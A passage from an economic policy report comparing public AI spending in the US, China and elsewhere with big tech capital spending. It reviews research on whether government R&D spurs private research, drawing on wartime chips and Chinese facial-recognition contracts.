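The Defense Department asked for far more. Its fiscal 2027 request totals about $1.45 trillion, of which $1.1 trillion would go through the ordinary annual process. The other $350 billion would come from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Nearly all the large new AI items are in the reconciliation portion.

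One item is $46 billion for what the administration calls "sovereign" AI infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, the administration says this would replace fragmented computing systems with "a unified, government-owned AI architecture". Another $53.6 billion would expand drone production, and $2.4 billion would go to AI-enabled deterrence, which the administration has described only vaguely.

Budget documents contain other figures for what looks like the same infrastructure. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" plan for hardened data centres that can handle secret material, and the first chips and supercomputers to go in them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports a separate $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence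 Infrastructure", all of which depends on reconciliation. The two smaller sums are probably parts of the $46 billion, so adding all three would count some money twice.

The Pentagon has requested about $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times the $225 million the group had in fiscal 2026. The group develops and fields large numbers of uncrewed systems. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst giving these figures at a hearing. She added that the Pentagon was combining these weapons with AI targeting at a pace its directive on autonomous weapons was not designed for.

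Neither chamber's spending bill included the reconciliation money, so the bills amounted to a $350 billion cut from the request, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Its Senate counterpart offered an additional $3 billion. These amounts are about 2% and 5% of the request for the group, but even the lower one is more than four times what the group had the year before.

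The Senate committee also moved nearly $69 billion of other items from the reconciliation request into its annual bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, drones and munitions among the modernisation priorities, but not the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. The bill is large and could still include smaller amounts for computing.

These committees have Republican majorities and broadly want a larger defence budget, but they objected to the method, which the House committee called "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* explains the objection more fully. Firms invest in new capacity when they expect orders year after year, and one-time money doesn't assure them of that. Reconciliation money also isn't extended when Congress misses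 its deadline and passes a stopgap budget, as it often does. And almost a year after Congress passed a large reconciliation law in 2025, the government had obligated only half of the defence money in it.

This delay matters to anyone who expects a sudden American surge in AI. If the Pentagon obligated $46 billion at the same speed, about $23 billion would be under contract after a year, and the data centres would still have to be built.

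By November 2026 it looked doubtful that Congress would approve the money. The House had passed the annual defence authorisation in July by 216 to 212, but Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A budget blueprint that the House passed the same month included only $60 billion for the Pentagon, mostly for that war (DeStefano, *Trump Tells Senate GOP to Move $350B Military Bill "IMMEDIATELY"*). After the elections, Trump urged the Senate to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took control in the new year. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said on 18 November that it was still an "open question" whether his party had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Congress also had to finish its ordinary spending bills by 11 December to avoid a government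 shutdown.

### China

The Chinese state invests mainly through funds that buy shares in companies. The largest one relevant to AI is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"). The finance ministry, state banks and other state investors set up its third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases combined. The fund is meant to make China less dependent on foreign chips, which the United States restricts. In January 2025, China also set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The third phase of the Big Fund is one of its investors, so these sums overlap too.

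These figures are the total capital that investors have promised to pay into each fund, not annual budgets, and the managers spend it over many years. Even if the third phase invested everything within five years, which would be fast, it would spend less than $10 billion a year. Unlike with a grant, the state receives shares for its money and may get some of it back.

The AI Plus initiative has no comparable budget. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ministries, provinces and state-owned companies have to find ways to meet them. The Communist Party's recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026 also emphasize applying AI throughout the economy, and they call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies such as chips. A five-year plan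 sets priorities for many budgets rather than allocating money. Provinces and cities also run their own funds and provide cheap computing, so no single document gives China's total government spending on AI.

The usual comparison between the United States and China is unreliable because a Chinese fund's capital over ten years or more, an American request for a single year and a target for adoption are different kinds of figures. On paper, though, the Pentagon's one-year request for AI infrastructure is about as large as the entire third phase of China's Big Fund.

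### Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, but companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion of that. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, to be built with private partners. The Commission wants European researchers and firms to be able to train very large models without depending on foreign cloud providers.

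The British government is spending less. It set aside £2 billion for its AI action plan in the June 2025 spending review and aims to expand the computing power available to public researchers twentyfold by 2030.

Gulf states invest oil money in AI and look for a return. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX was one of the first investors in Stargate, the American data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company the kingdom launched in May 2025. Neither has a programme budget to compare with a ministry's, and some of their money pays for computers in the United States.

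Japan announced in November 2024 that it would provide more than ¥10 trillion (then about $65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. Much of this supports chip factories, and the total includes loan guarantees as well as subsidies. South Korea's government proposed 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in its 2026 budget, roughly three times the previous year's figure, aiming to make the country one of the top three in AI. In March 2024, India approved about $1.25 billion for AI over five years, and the largest share pays for computing that startups and researchers can use at a subsidised price.

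The sums outside the United States are those that governments announced in 2024 and 2025, and later budgets may have changed some of them.

| State | Programme and sum | Period | Instrument | Stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Genesis Mission, over $5 billion | Announced July 2026 | Awards, data, facilities | Faster science; staying ahead of China | Committed; unclear how much is new |
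| United States | Genesis call for projects, $293 million | From March 2026 | Research awards | As above | 278 projects chosen |
| United States | Computing for intelligence agencies, $9 billion | Reported May 2026 | State-owned compute | Analysing intelligence | Requested; another $800 million moved from other uses |
| United States | Pentagon AI infrastructure, $46 billion | Fiscal 2027 | State-owned compute | Military advantage | Requested |
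| United States | Autonomous warfare group, about $55 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Development and procurement | Large numbers of drones | Requested; committees offer $1 billion to $3 billion |
| China | Big Fund, third phase, $47.5 billion | From 2024 | Equity | Independence in chips | Capital promised, invested over years |
| China | National AI fund, $8 billion | From 2025 | Equity | Building an AI industry | As above; overlaps with the Big Fund |
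| European Union | Gigafactories, €20 billion | Announced 2025 | Public-private fund | European computing capacity | Announced |
| United Kingdom | AI action plan, £2 billion | From 2025 | Mainly compute and research | Growth and national capability | Allocated |
| Japan | Chips and AI, about $65 billion | To fiscal 2030 | Subsidies, investment, guarantees | Rebuilding the chip industry | Planned |
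| South Korea | AI budget, about $7 billion | 2026 | Annual budget | A place in the top three | Proposed |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, $1.25 billion | Five years from 2024 | Subsidised compute, grants | Access for domestic firms | Approved |

### Against the companies' budgets

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $725 billion or so of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). The total is now higher because Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion in July (Fortune) and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE).

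At $725 billion a year, the four companies spend about $2 billion a day. They spend the equivalent of the Energy Department's $293 million call in three and a half hours, the whole Genesis commitment in two and a half days, the intelligence agencies' $9 billion in four and a half days, and the Pentagon's $46 billion in a little over three weeks.

The ratio of private to public money depends on which public funds one counts. If Congress granted the Pentagon's full AI infrastructure request and the agencies' $9 billion request, and if the Genesis commitment were all cash, the government would have about $60 billion, and the four companies would outspend it twelve to one. If one counts only the Genesis commitment and the $800 million already moved, the ratio is about 125 to one.

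Both ratios are rough. The companies' figure includes spending abroad and on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out other companies' spending and all researchers' salaries. The public figure leaves out classified programmes, ordinary software contracts and the AI research that NSF and the armed services already fund. Correcting for all this could change the ratios a lot, but it probably wouldn't bring government spending up to the companies' level.

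In the mid-1960s the federal government paid for about two thirds of all research and development in the United States, according to NSF statistics. Its share is now around a fifth, and business pays for most of the rest. When the government funded two thirds of the country's research, it could choose what the country worked on. Now it can add to what companies are doing or buy some of it, but doubling the Genesis Mission would barely affect the market for chips.

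The comparison is similar when the sums are measured as shares of GDP. The Senate committee puts a defence budget of $1.07 trillion at 3.22% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. The four companies' plan is worth about 2.2% of GDP, more than five times the peak share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The $60 billion of public money would be about 0.18%, less than half that peak, and Congress hasn't granted most of it. Adding the drones would bring the total to about 0.34%, close to the Apollo level, but a large part of the money counted as AI spending would then pay for small aircraft.

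The federal government still funds about two fifths of American basic research, where companies see less chance of profit. That makes the proposed NSF cut more serious than its size suggests. Four companies could replace the $4.8 billion cut with less than three days of their capital spending, but they have little reason to pay for discoveries that their competitors could use for free.

### How much of it is for AGI

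Almost none of the public money in these programmes is explicitly for building AGI. The Genesis challenges apply AI to chronic disease, childhood cancer, the power grid and semiconductor design. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* reports that one challenge would speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The autonomous warfare group wants AI that can fly a drone, and the intelligence agencies want to run models on their intercepts. China's AI Plus initiative is designed to promote the adoption of AI.

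Like Chessen and Martell, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects the country that spreads AI most effectively to gain the decisive edge. He argues this in a research memo that Liu cites. If he is right, spending on applications is the sensible way to compete. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, justifies the programme in more alarming terms, warning of "strategic surprise" and of rivals doing things from which the United States could not recover. The programme mostly pays scientists to use AI in their own fields, although his warning sounds like an argument for racing to AGI.

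Computers are the main exception, because the same machines can train a new model or run an existing one. If the Pentagon got its $46 billion, it could in principle use the data centres to train very capable models of its own. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the data centres were for the growth and deployment of AI across the federal government, which suggests running models that companies have already built. Europe's gigafactories and China's chip fund could also support work on AGI, even if the government had never budgeted for it.

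The money openly aimed at AGI is private, spent by OpenAI and some of its competitors, which name AGI as their goal. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the $725 billion will go to training more general systems and how much to answering customers' questions. A government could be running a secret programme, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, but one on the scale of the leading companies would need enormous numbers of chips. US intelligence agencies are struggling to find enough chips for their present work, which is some evidence that the United States has no such programme.

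## Whether public research money raises private research

Governments spend far less on AI than the biggest technology companies, so their spending can't directly add much to AI research. It could still matter if it changed how companies spent their own money. Economists have measured this effect in aerospace, electronics and other fields, and several recent studies find that public research encourages private research, at least for a few years. But the studies disagree about defence research, which is the nearest precedent for a state AGI programme.

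### How firms gain from other people's grants

In 1971 scientists set up the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and American research agencies have paid for much of it since. Working out one shape could take a laboratory years. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaFold system, which predicts these shapes, on around 170,000 examples from the archive, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the result. DeepMind used the archive for free, and no single company would have paid for all that laboratory work.

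The most obvious spillover is published knowledge, but trained people are another. A doctoral student on a public grant spends years learning which experiments fail and why, and the company that later hires her gets this experience while paying only her salary. Firms can also use public equipment that they would never build themselves, as drug companies do with the Energy Department's X-ray facilities. When a public laboratory shows whether a method works, the next firm can skip the early failures, which makes follow-on research cheaper and more likely to be profitable.

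The same grant can also hurt a firm, by driving up the price of the specialists and equipment it needs.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, tried to measure the combined effect on the whole American economy. They tracked what happened after Congress changed the research budgets of five agencies: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Using budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers, they identified the motives for 257 large changes between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research in the 2009 stimulus package, because a recession can on its own affect later productivity. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

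Fieldhouse and Mertens express their results in terms of R&D capital, the accumulated value of past research minus depreciation. When extra non-defence funding raised the government's R&D capital by 1%, the number of people working in research rose by up to 0.5% within three to eight years. New doctorates in science and engineering rose by more than 1% after about ten years, and an index of commercially valuable patents rose by up to 2%. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, rose last. It didn't change for several years, and was about 0.2% higher after 15 years.

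A gain of 0.2% across the economy is worth a lot compared with what the research cost. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that non-defence research returns between 140% and 210% a year to society, and credit it with a fifth of the growth in American business productivity since the Second World War. Some scepticism about such high returns is reasonable, since the estimates come from one country's history and from following each change in funding for 15 years while much else was going on. Leaving out NASA's budgets gives nearly the same estimate, though a less precise one, so the result doesn't depend only on the moon landing.

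Some of the gain was also indirect. After the research budgets rose, state and local governments built more roads and buildings, particularly schools and universities. Fieldhouse and Mertens have to subtract the effect of this construction to isolate the effect of the research.

### What companies do with their own money

Public and private research both respond to opportunity, so it is hard to tell whether public research causes private research. If a new type of engine becomes feasible, the Pentagon and the aircraft companies may both spend more on engines that year, and the companies would have done so without the Pentagon.

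*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses military budgets to separate the effect of public research money from that of an industry's commercial prospects. It covers industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual French firms. It predicts each industry's defence research funding, roughly by dividing the country's total military research budget according to each industry's usual share. When the total jumps because of a war or a new government, predicted funding rises a lot in aerospace and hardly at all in food processing, whatever the commercial prospects of either. If private research then grows faster in aerospace, the military money is the likely reason.

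Moretti and his co-authors found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to a rise of about 5% in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Productivity also rose, as did private research in the same industry in other countries. The increase abroad is good for the world economy, but it would worry a defence ministry.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that federal R&D can raise private R&D, but by much less after non-defence increases. For every extra dollar of federal non-defence R&D capital, private R&D capital rose by at most 20 cents. For every extra dollar of defence R&D capital, it rose by 85 cents within about five years, then fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been.

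The two studies agree more than this suggests. Moretti and his co-authors relate private research to government research from shortly before, so they would detect the early rise that Fieldhouse and Mertens see but miss the later fall. They also compare industries. If aerospace companies hire engineers away from carmakers, the comparison looks like crowding in, even though the country has no more engineers. National totals also count the carmakers' loss.

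It is less certain why the private money disappears again. Defence research budgets tend to rise along with military purchases, and in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data each extra dollar of defence R&D capital came with up to $1.88 of additional military equipment. Companies may pay for some research themselves to win those orders, then stop when the build-up ends. That would explain the timing, but Fieldhouse and Mertens don't test it.

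### Why defence research may spread less

Fieldhouse and Mertens find little evidence that defence research makes the rest of the economy more productive in the long run. Productivity rose between two and eight years after an increase in defence research, but the rise didn't last. These results don't rule out a lasting effect. In one version of their analysis, the estimated contribution of defence research is close to zero, but the margin of error includes an effect almost four times as large as their estimate for non-defence research. The benefits might also take more than 15 years to appear.

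They suggest secrecy as a plausible reason. Governments classify military work to keep it from rivals, which also keeps it from domestic firms, whereas NASA and the National Institutes of Health have offices whose job is to pass on their discoveries. But secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the vast majority of American defence research is unclassified, according to *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024).

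Defence and non-defence increases also fund different kinds of research. After a defence increase, up to 66 cents of each extra dollar of government research spending went to development, meaning work to make or improve a particular product. After a non-defence increase, up to 32 cents went to basic research, and this part stayed up even when the rest of the money was withdrawn. Basic research into how materials behave at high temperatures is useful to many industries, while development work such as fitting a radar to one aircraft mostly helps that aircraft.

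Howell and her co-authors show that the way a military agency asks for research also matters. The US Air Force gives small companies awards to develop technology. Traditionally it told them exactly what it wanted, in one case a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added a second competition, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

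Government experts scored the applications, and the Air Force funded them from the highest score down until the money ran out. A firm just above the cut-off is probably very similar to one just below it, so any later difference between them is likely to come from the award. Howell and her co-authors made this comparison among 2,283 firms that had applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

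Winning an open award made a firm 12 percentage points more likely to attract venture capital. The average for all these firms was about 7%. It also made the firm 8.9 points more likely to obtain a patent and 11.4 points more likely to win a defence contract outside the small-business programme. Winning an award for a prescribed topic had none of these effects. Its only clear effect was to make the firm more likely to win further awards from the small-business programme, so some firms could live on grants without ever selling anything. The open awards worked better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 for the first phase compared with $150,000.

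Part of the difference could be that open competitions attract livelier companies, since open applicants were more often based in places like Silicon Valley and more often already had venture capital. But the open awards also helped firms that had previously applied for prescribed topics, and winning an award for a less narrowly worded prescribed topic did lead to more patenting. This is probably because the firms already had a commercial product in mind, and the award let them show investors that the armed forces might buy it too.

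These benefits went to the firms that got the money, so they aren't spillovers, and the comparison can't show whether the venture capital would otherwise have gone to a competitor. Still, they suggest that an agency loses something by deciding in advance exactly what it wants. An AGI programme with a fixed target and a few chosen contractors would resemble the old competition more than the new one.

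### The war and the moon

Large emergency programmes resemble a race for AGI more than small-business awards do. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid companies and universities to work on radar and many other technologies during the Second World War. They collected data on every invention the office funded and compared the places and technologies that received more of this work with those that received less.

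Clusters of technology companies formed where the wartime money had gone, and these places had more new high-tech firms and more jobs until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat discussed one example on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Route 128 outside Boston, which was the best-known technology district in the United States before Silicon Valley. They think the clusters kept growing because firms near one another have a choice of staff and suppliers. Besides increasing the amount of research, the programme permanently shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies the office had funded.

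The space race seems to have had a much smaller lasting effect. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) tried to separate the effect of NASA's money from NASA's tendency to hire companies that were already good. They used declassified CIA documents to identify technologies relevant to space, then looked for American counties whose industries had specialised in them before the race began. Soviet progress brought those counties a windfall. Between 1947 and 1992, NASA's contractors raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing. People moved to these areas for the jobs, but too few for the gains to have come entirely at other counties' expense.

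Even so, Kantor and Whalley call the economic effects "only modest". They had used the word "meaningful" in a version of the paper circulated two years earlier (Kantor and Whalley 2023), so the label is partly a matter of judgement. According to a summary by Florida State University, where Kantor works, the contracts mainly benefited certain industries and regions, with few signs of wider technological spillovers. Kantor and Whalley argue that the benefits stayed narrow because the space programme mostly sped up and combined existing technologies to reach a political goal. Kantor advises judging a moonshot mainly by whether it achieves its stated goal.

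This conflicts with Fieldhouse and Mertens, who find that changes in NASA's budget alone raised national productivity about as much as other non-defence research did, but later. Both results can be right. Comparing counties can find gains near the contractors, but it can't detect improvements that reach every county equally, such as a better way of managing large projects or a published result in physics. National figures include those improvements. But NASA grew very fast only once, in the 1960s, and it's hard to be sure that one surge caused productivity gains ten or fifteen years later.

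The wartime programme was as applied as Apollo and much more secret, so neither trait alone can explain why it seems to have done more. Its technologies were probably more useful to civilians, since electronics went into thousands of products while there was little civilian demand for moon rockets. The secrecy also ended quickly. After 1945 the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published what it had learned in 28 volumes, which any company could buy.

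### When more spending means higher pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and a country can't produce many more physicists in a year. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee examined how much government research money ended up as higher pay. He used a large official survey of American workers to compare the wages of scientists and engineers with federal research spending over time. Wages rose with spending, especially for groups the military needed, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He calculated that, because of these higher wages, the usual estimates of what research policy achieves might be 30% to 50% too high.

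Goolsbee's finding also makes crowding in harder to interpret. Suppose a company employs 250 researchers at $400,000 a year each, for a total of $100 million. A new public programme starts hiring, and the going rate rises to $440,000. If the company keeps everyone, its research spending rises to $110 million. A statistician would record a 10% increase in private research after an increase in public research, although the company is doing the same work. If the company keeps its budget at $100 million, it can afford only 227 researchers, and the statistician would record no change although the company has lost nearly a tenth of its research staff.

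Moretti and his co-authors addressed this problem in a 2019 version of their paper by looking at employment and wages as well as spending. They concluded that firms employed more researchers rather than just paying them more. Goolsbee's evidence is American and older, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other, and a public programme could easily raise both pay and employment.

Current government funding for AI research is too small to affect researchers' pay much. The first-phase Genesis awards are worth at most $750,000 each, often shared between several institutions, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies are now bidding researchers away from universities and the government. A programme with a budget like Apollo's would affect pay more, because it would need many of the few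 thousand people who know how to train the largest models, and most of them already work for the firms it was meant to help.

More people would eventually train for these jobs, but in Fieldhouse and Mertens's results, the number of new doctorates rises clearly only seven or eight years after the money is approved. If superintelligence arrives as soon as the AI Futures Project thinks it could, a crash programme would be competing for people who are already trained for most of its duration.

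The supply of chips, like the supply of researchers, is hard to increase in the short run. A new chip factory takes years to build, and until it opens, a chip in a government data centre is one that a company can't buy. The crowding out would be worse if the government used its power to put its own orders first. In the longer run, the supply of chips may be easier to increase than the supply of researchers, because manufacturers can build more factories when they expect steady orders.

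### Why the estimates don't carry over to AI

Economists usually report the link between public and private research as an elasticity, the percentage change in one that goes with a 1% change in the other. If private research rises by 5% when public research rises by 10%, the elasticity is 0.5, which is close to what Moretti and his co-authors found. Applying this elasticity to AI looks straightforward.

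If a $5 billion public programme, the size of the Genesis commitment, grew by 10%, or $0.5 billion, private spending would rise by 5% at an elasticity of 0.5. The four largest American technology companies plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and 5% of that is about $36 billion. Each extra public dollar would therefore produce roughly $72 of private spending.

These numbers are only an illustration. The $725 billion is capital spending, whereas the elasticity describes research, and the $5 billion isn't an ordinary annual budget. But better figures wouldn't fix the main problem, which becomes visible when the elasticity is turned into dollars:

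extra private dollars per public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)

In the example, private spending is 145 times public spending, and half of 145 is about 72. The effect is so large almost entirely because public spending is so small. If the government cut its programme to $50 million, the same formula would put the effect at more than $7,000 of private money for each public dollar.

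Researchers estimated these elasticities in settings where the state paid for a much larger share of research. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, government R&D capital averaged 6.6% of GDP and business R&D capital 6.3%. With the two about equal, an elasticity of 0.5 means that each extra public dollar raises private research by about 50 cents. In the mid-1960s, when the federal government paid for two thirds of American research, the same elasticity would have meant about 25 cents. Those amounts are believable, but companies will not spend another $72 million on AI because a national laboratory received another $1 million.

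Using dollars instead of percentages doesn't solve the problem either. If each public dollar brings in 20 cents of private research, as Fieldhouse and Mertens found for non-defence funding, the extra $0.5 billion would bring in $100 million. The same historical finding can also be written as an elasticity of about 0.12, given the average sizes of the two stocks in their data. Applied to $725 billion, that gives about $9 billion. The two answers differ by a factor of ninety because nobody has observed what happens when private spending is so much larger than public spending.

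It is more useful to ask whether the public money provides something that companies lack and can't easily buy. Another $0.5 billion of computing would make little difference to the largest firms. The same amount spent on mathematicians, or on a new archive like the one behind AlphaFold, might be worth far more to them than its cost, or nothing at all. An average taken from aerospace and medicine can't show which it will be.

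### A secret AGI programme

If a government ran an AGI programme in the open, publishing its research and funding many universities and firms, the best guide to its effects would be the evidence on non-defence research. That evidence suggests that spillovers are real, but most of the productivity gain takes 8 to 15 years to appear, so it could easily come after the race that justified the spending has ended.

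A government that fears a rival has a strong reason not to share the research it funds. Moretti and his co-authors found that public research money also raises private research in the same industry abroad, and a published method for training better models would be as useful in Beijing as in California. A programme that gives more help to domestic firms outside it is likely to give more help to foreign firms too.

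During the Second World War, the US patent office barred the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications from disclosing their work, particularly in fields such as radar, electronics and cryptography. It lifted nearly all of these orders when the war ended. Daniel Gross found in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) that the firms concerned moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. The orders kept the technology out of public view, as intended, but they also made the inventions harder to sell and harder for other inventors to build on.

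A secret AGI programme would combine most of the features that seem to limit spillovers. It would aim at one product, which the government would specify in advance, and its few contractors would have to keep the results secret. Outside firms couldn't read about the methods or use the machines. They could still hire people who left, as far as security rules allowed, and they might learn from the programme's success that AGI was possible, which can be valuable in itself. But the programme would compete with them for researchers and chips straight away, just as an open one would.

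The leading companies are already secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, its training data or the computing used to train it. Openly published government-funded research could therefore be worth more to smaller firms than it was when the big laboratories published their best work. A classified programme would offer those firms little, and it would employ researchers who might otherwise have published.

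Firms inside the programme would be in a much better position, since they would see the results and keep experienced staff. They would also be paid, and selling to the government can help a company in ways that research grants don't, as with early American purchases of microchips or the Chinese state's contracts for facial recognition.

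## How government contracts feed into commercial AI products

A firm that wins a government contract may later sell the same product, or what it learned from the work, to other customers. Government orders can keep a factory busy until its costs fall. The work can give a firm data that only the state holds. Other customers may trust a product more because the armed forces use it, and some features the government paid for may also suit a bank. American chip makers in the 1960s and Chinese facial-recognition firms in the 2010s each gained in one of these ways. The leading AI companies are in a different position because the government is a tiny part of their business.

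### Chips for missiles and the moon

An integrated circuit, or microchip, puts several transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the first ones were slow, replaced only a handful of components and cost many times as much as the separate parts. Makers of office machines had little reason to buy them, but they appealed to missile designers because they were small and used little power. In 1961 an engineer at Texas Instruments built the Air Force a demonstration computer in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts.

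Two government programmes committed to integrated circuits in 1962. That autumn, Texas Instruments won a contract to develop and produce 13 custom circuits for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile, according to the Computer History Museum. In November, NASA approved chips made by Fairchild for Apollo's guidance computer. Apollo needed 200,000 of them and was the largest user of chips until about 1965, when Minuteman overtook it. The museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* and its page on the missile give roughly the same account of the two programmes' chip use.

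Orders like these matter because chip makers learn by producing. Suppose a silicon wafer costs $1,000 to process and has room for 100 chips. If only 10 work, each working chip costs $100. Once engineers have tracked down enough faults for 50 to work, each costs $20. But they have to process a lot of wafers to find the faults, so somebody has to buy the chips while they are still expensive.

Early sales figures show who that was. History of Computer Communications takes them from a book by the economist Richard Nelson. The last column is the difference between the first two.

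| Year | All chip shipments | Bought by the US government | Government share | Bought by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $0 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $1 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $6 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $70 million |
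| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $130 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $197 million |

The government's share fell even though it bought more every year. Between 1965 and 1968 it doubled its purchases, while other customers increased theirs ninefold.

Good price figures are harder to find. A passage copied into an internet forum thread, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*, says that MIT, which designed the Apollo computer, paid $1,000 a chip in its first order, $15 in 1963 and $1.58 in 1969. The source is weak, and it puts the government's share in 1963 at 85%, not 94%. Even if the prices are right, they don't measure learning alone, because by 1963 MIT was ordering chips in lots of 3,000, and manufacturers usually charge much less per item for large orders. In addition, most customers in the late 1960s were private.

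Historians disagree about how much the industry owed to these purchases. FedTech (2018) quotes the researcher Slomovic, who holds that the Apollo and Minuteman decisions "were responsible for moving integrated circuits into large-scale production". But engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the chip without a government contract, and Fairchild was already selling it commercially in 1961, a year before NASA's approval, so it evidently expected to find private customers. Chiappa (2015), in *Gov. & the machine(s) we love*, takes the 1961 date from a history of the Apollo computer.

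The government was almost the only buyer of chips in 1962 and 1963, so it probably brought mass production forward, though nobody can say by how many years. This would fit Kantor and Whalley's view that the space programme mostly sped up existing technologies, although in this case the speed was very valuable. Apollo and Minuteman may also have helped in different ways. Apollo used many copies of one standard type of chip that other customers could also buy, whereas Minuteman's circuits were designed for one missile.

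### Police cameras and shopping centres

In August 2018 an AI firm signed a contract to provide a police department in Heilongjiang, a province in north-eastern China, with a facial-recognition system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm doing such work can train its software on police images that no private company could collect, then use that software in another product, such as a system that follows shoppers around a store. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether Chinese firms gained commercially in this way.

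They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each firm's software products using the official register in which Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. To separate software meant for businesses from software meant for the government, they labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a program to classify the rest.

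Beraja and his co-authors looked only at firms with contracts from public security agencies such as the police. They compared firms whose first contract came with a lot of surveillance data with those whose first contract came with little. Comparing firms with and without contracts would have proved little, because better firms win more contracts, and a contract brings money, contacts and prestige as well as data. The researchers couldn't see the data, so they estimated it from the number of modern surveillance cameras per resident that the local authorities had bought by the time of the contract. They called a contract data-rich if the area was above the median and data-scarce if it was below. The data-rich group had 387 firms and the data-scarce group had 532.

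They then compared how each group's output changed after the contract:

effect of the data = change after a data-rich contract − change after a data-scarce contract

Three years after receiving their contracts, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than before, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more, after adjusting for industry-wide trends. The difference of 1.9 products is about 20% of what the firms had typically released before their contracts. This estimate is not very precise, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The gap was about one product after a year and half a product after eighteen months, so it didn't grow steadily.

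Data-rich contracts also led firms to produce 2.9 more government products than data-scarce ones did, an increase of 52%. On average, the firms produced more for their private customers too, rather than neglecting them to serve the police.

### Why the authors credit the data

Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, so they might have grown anyway. But the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, and the result hardly changed when Beraja and his co-authors controlled for each firm's age, capital, outside funding and earlier software.

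Data-rich contracts might also have been worth more money, involved different tasks or come from richer areas with more private customers, but adjusting for all of these made little difference. To test whether winning a contract helped by signalling a firm's quality to customers, the researchers looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. Customers would have learned little new about such a firm's quality from another contract, yet the effect of the data remained. It also remained after the researchers left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might be most valuable, and contracts in a firm's home province, where it might know the officials.

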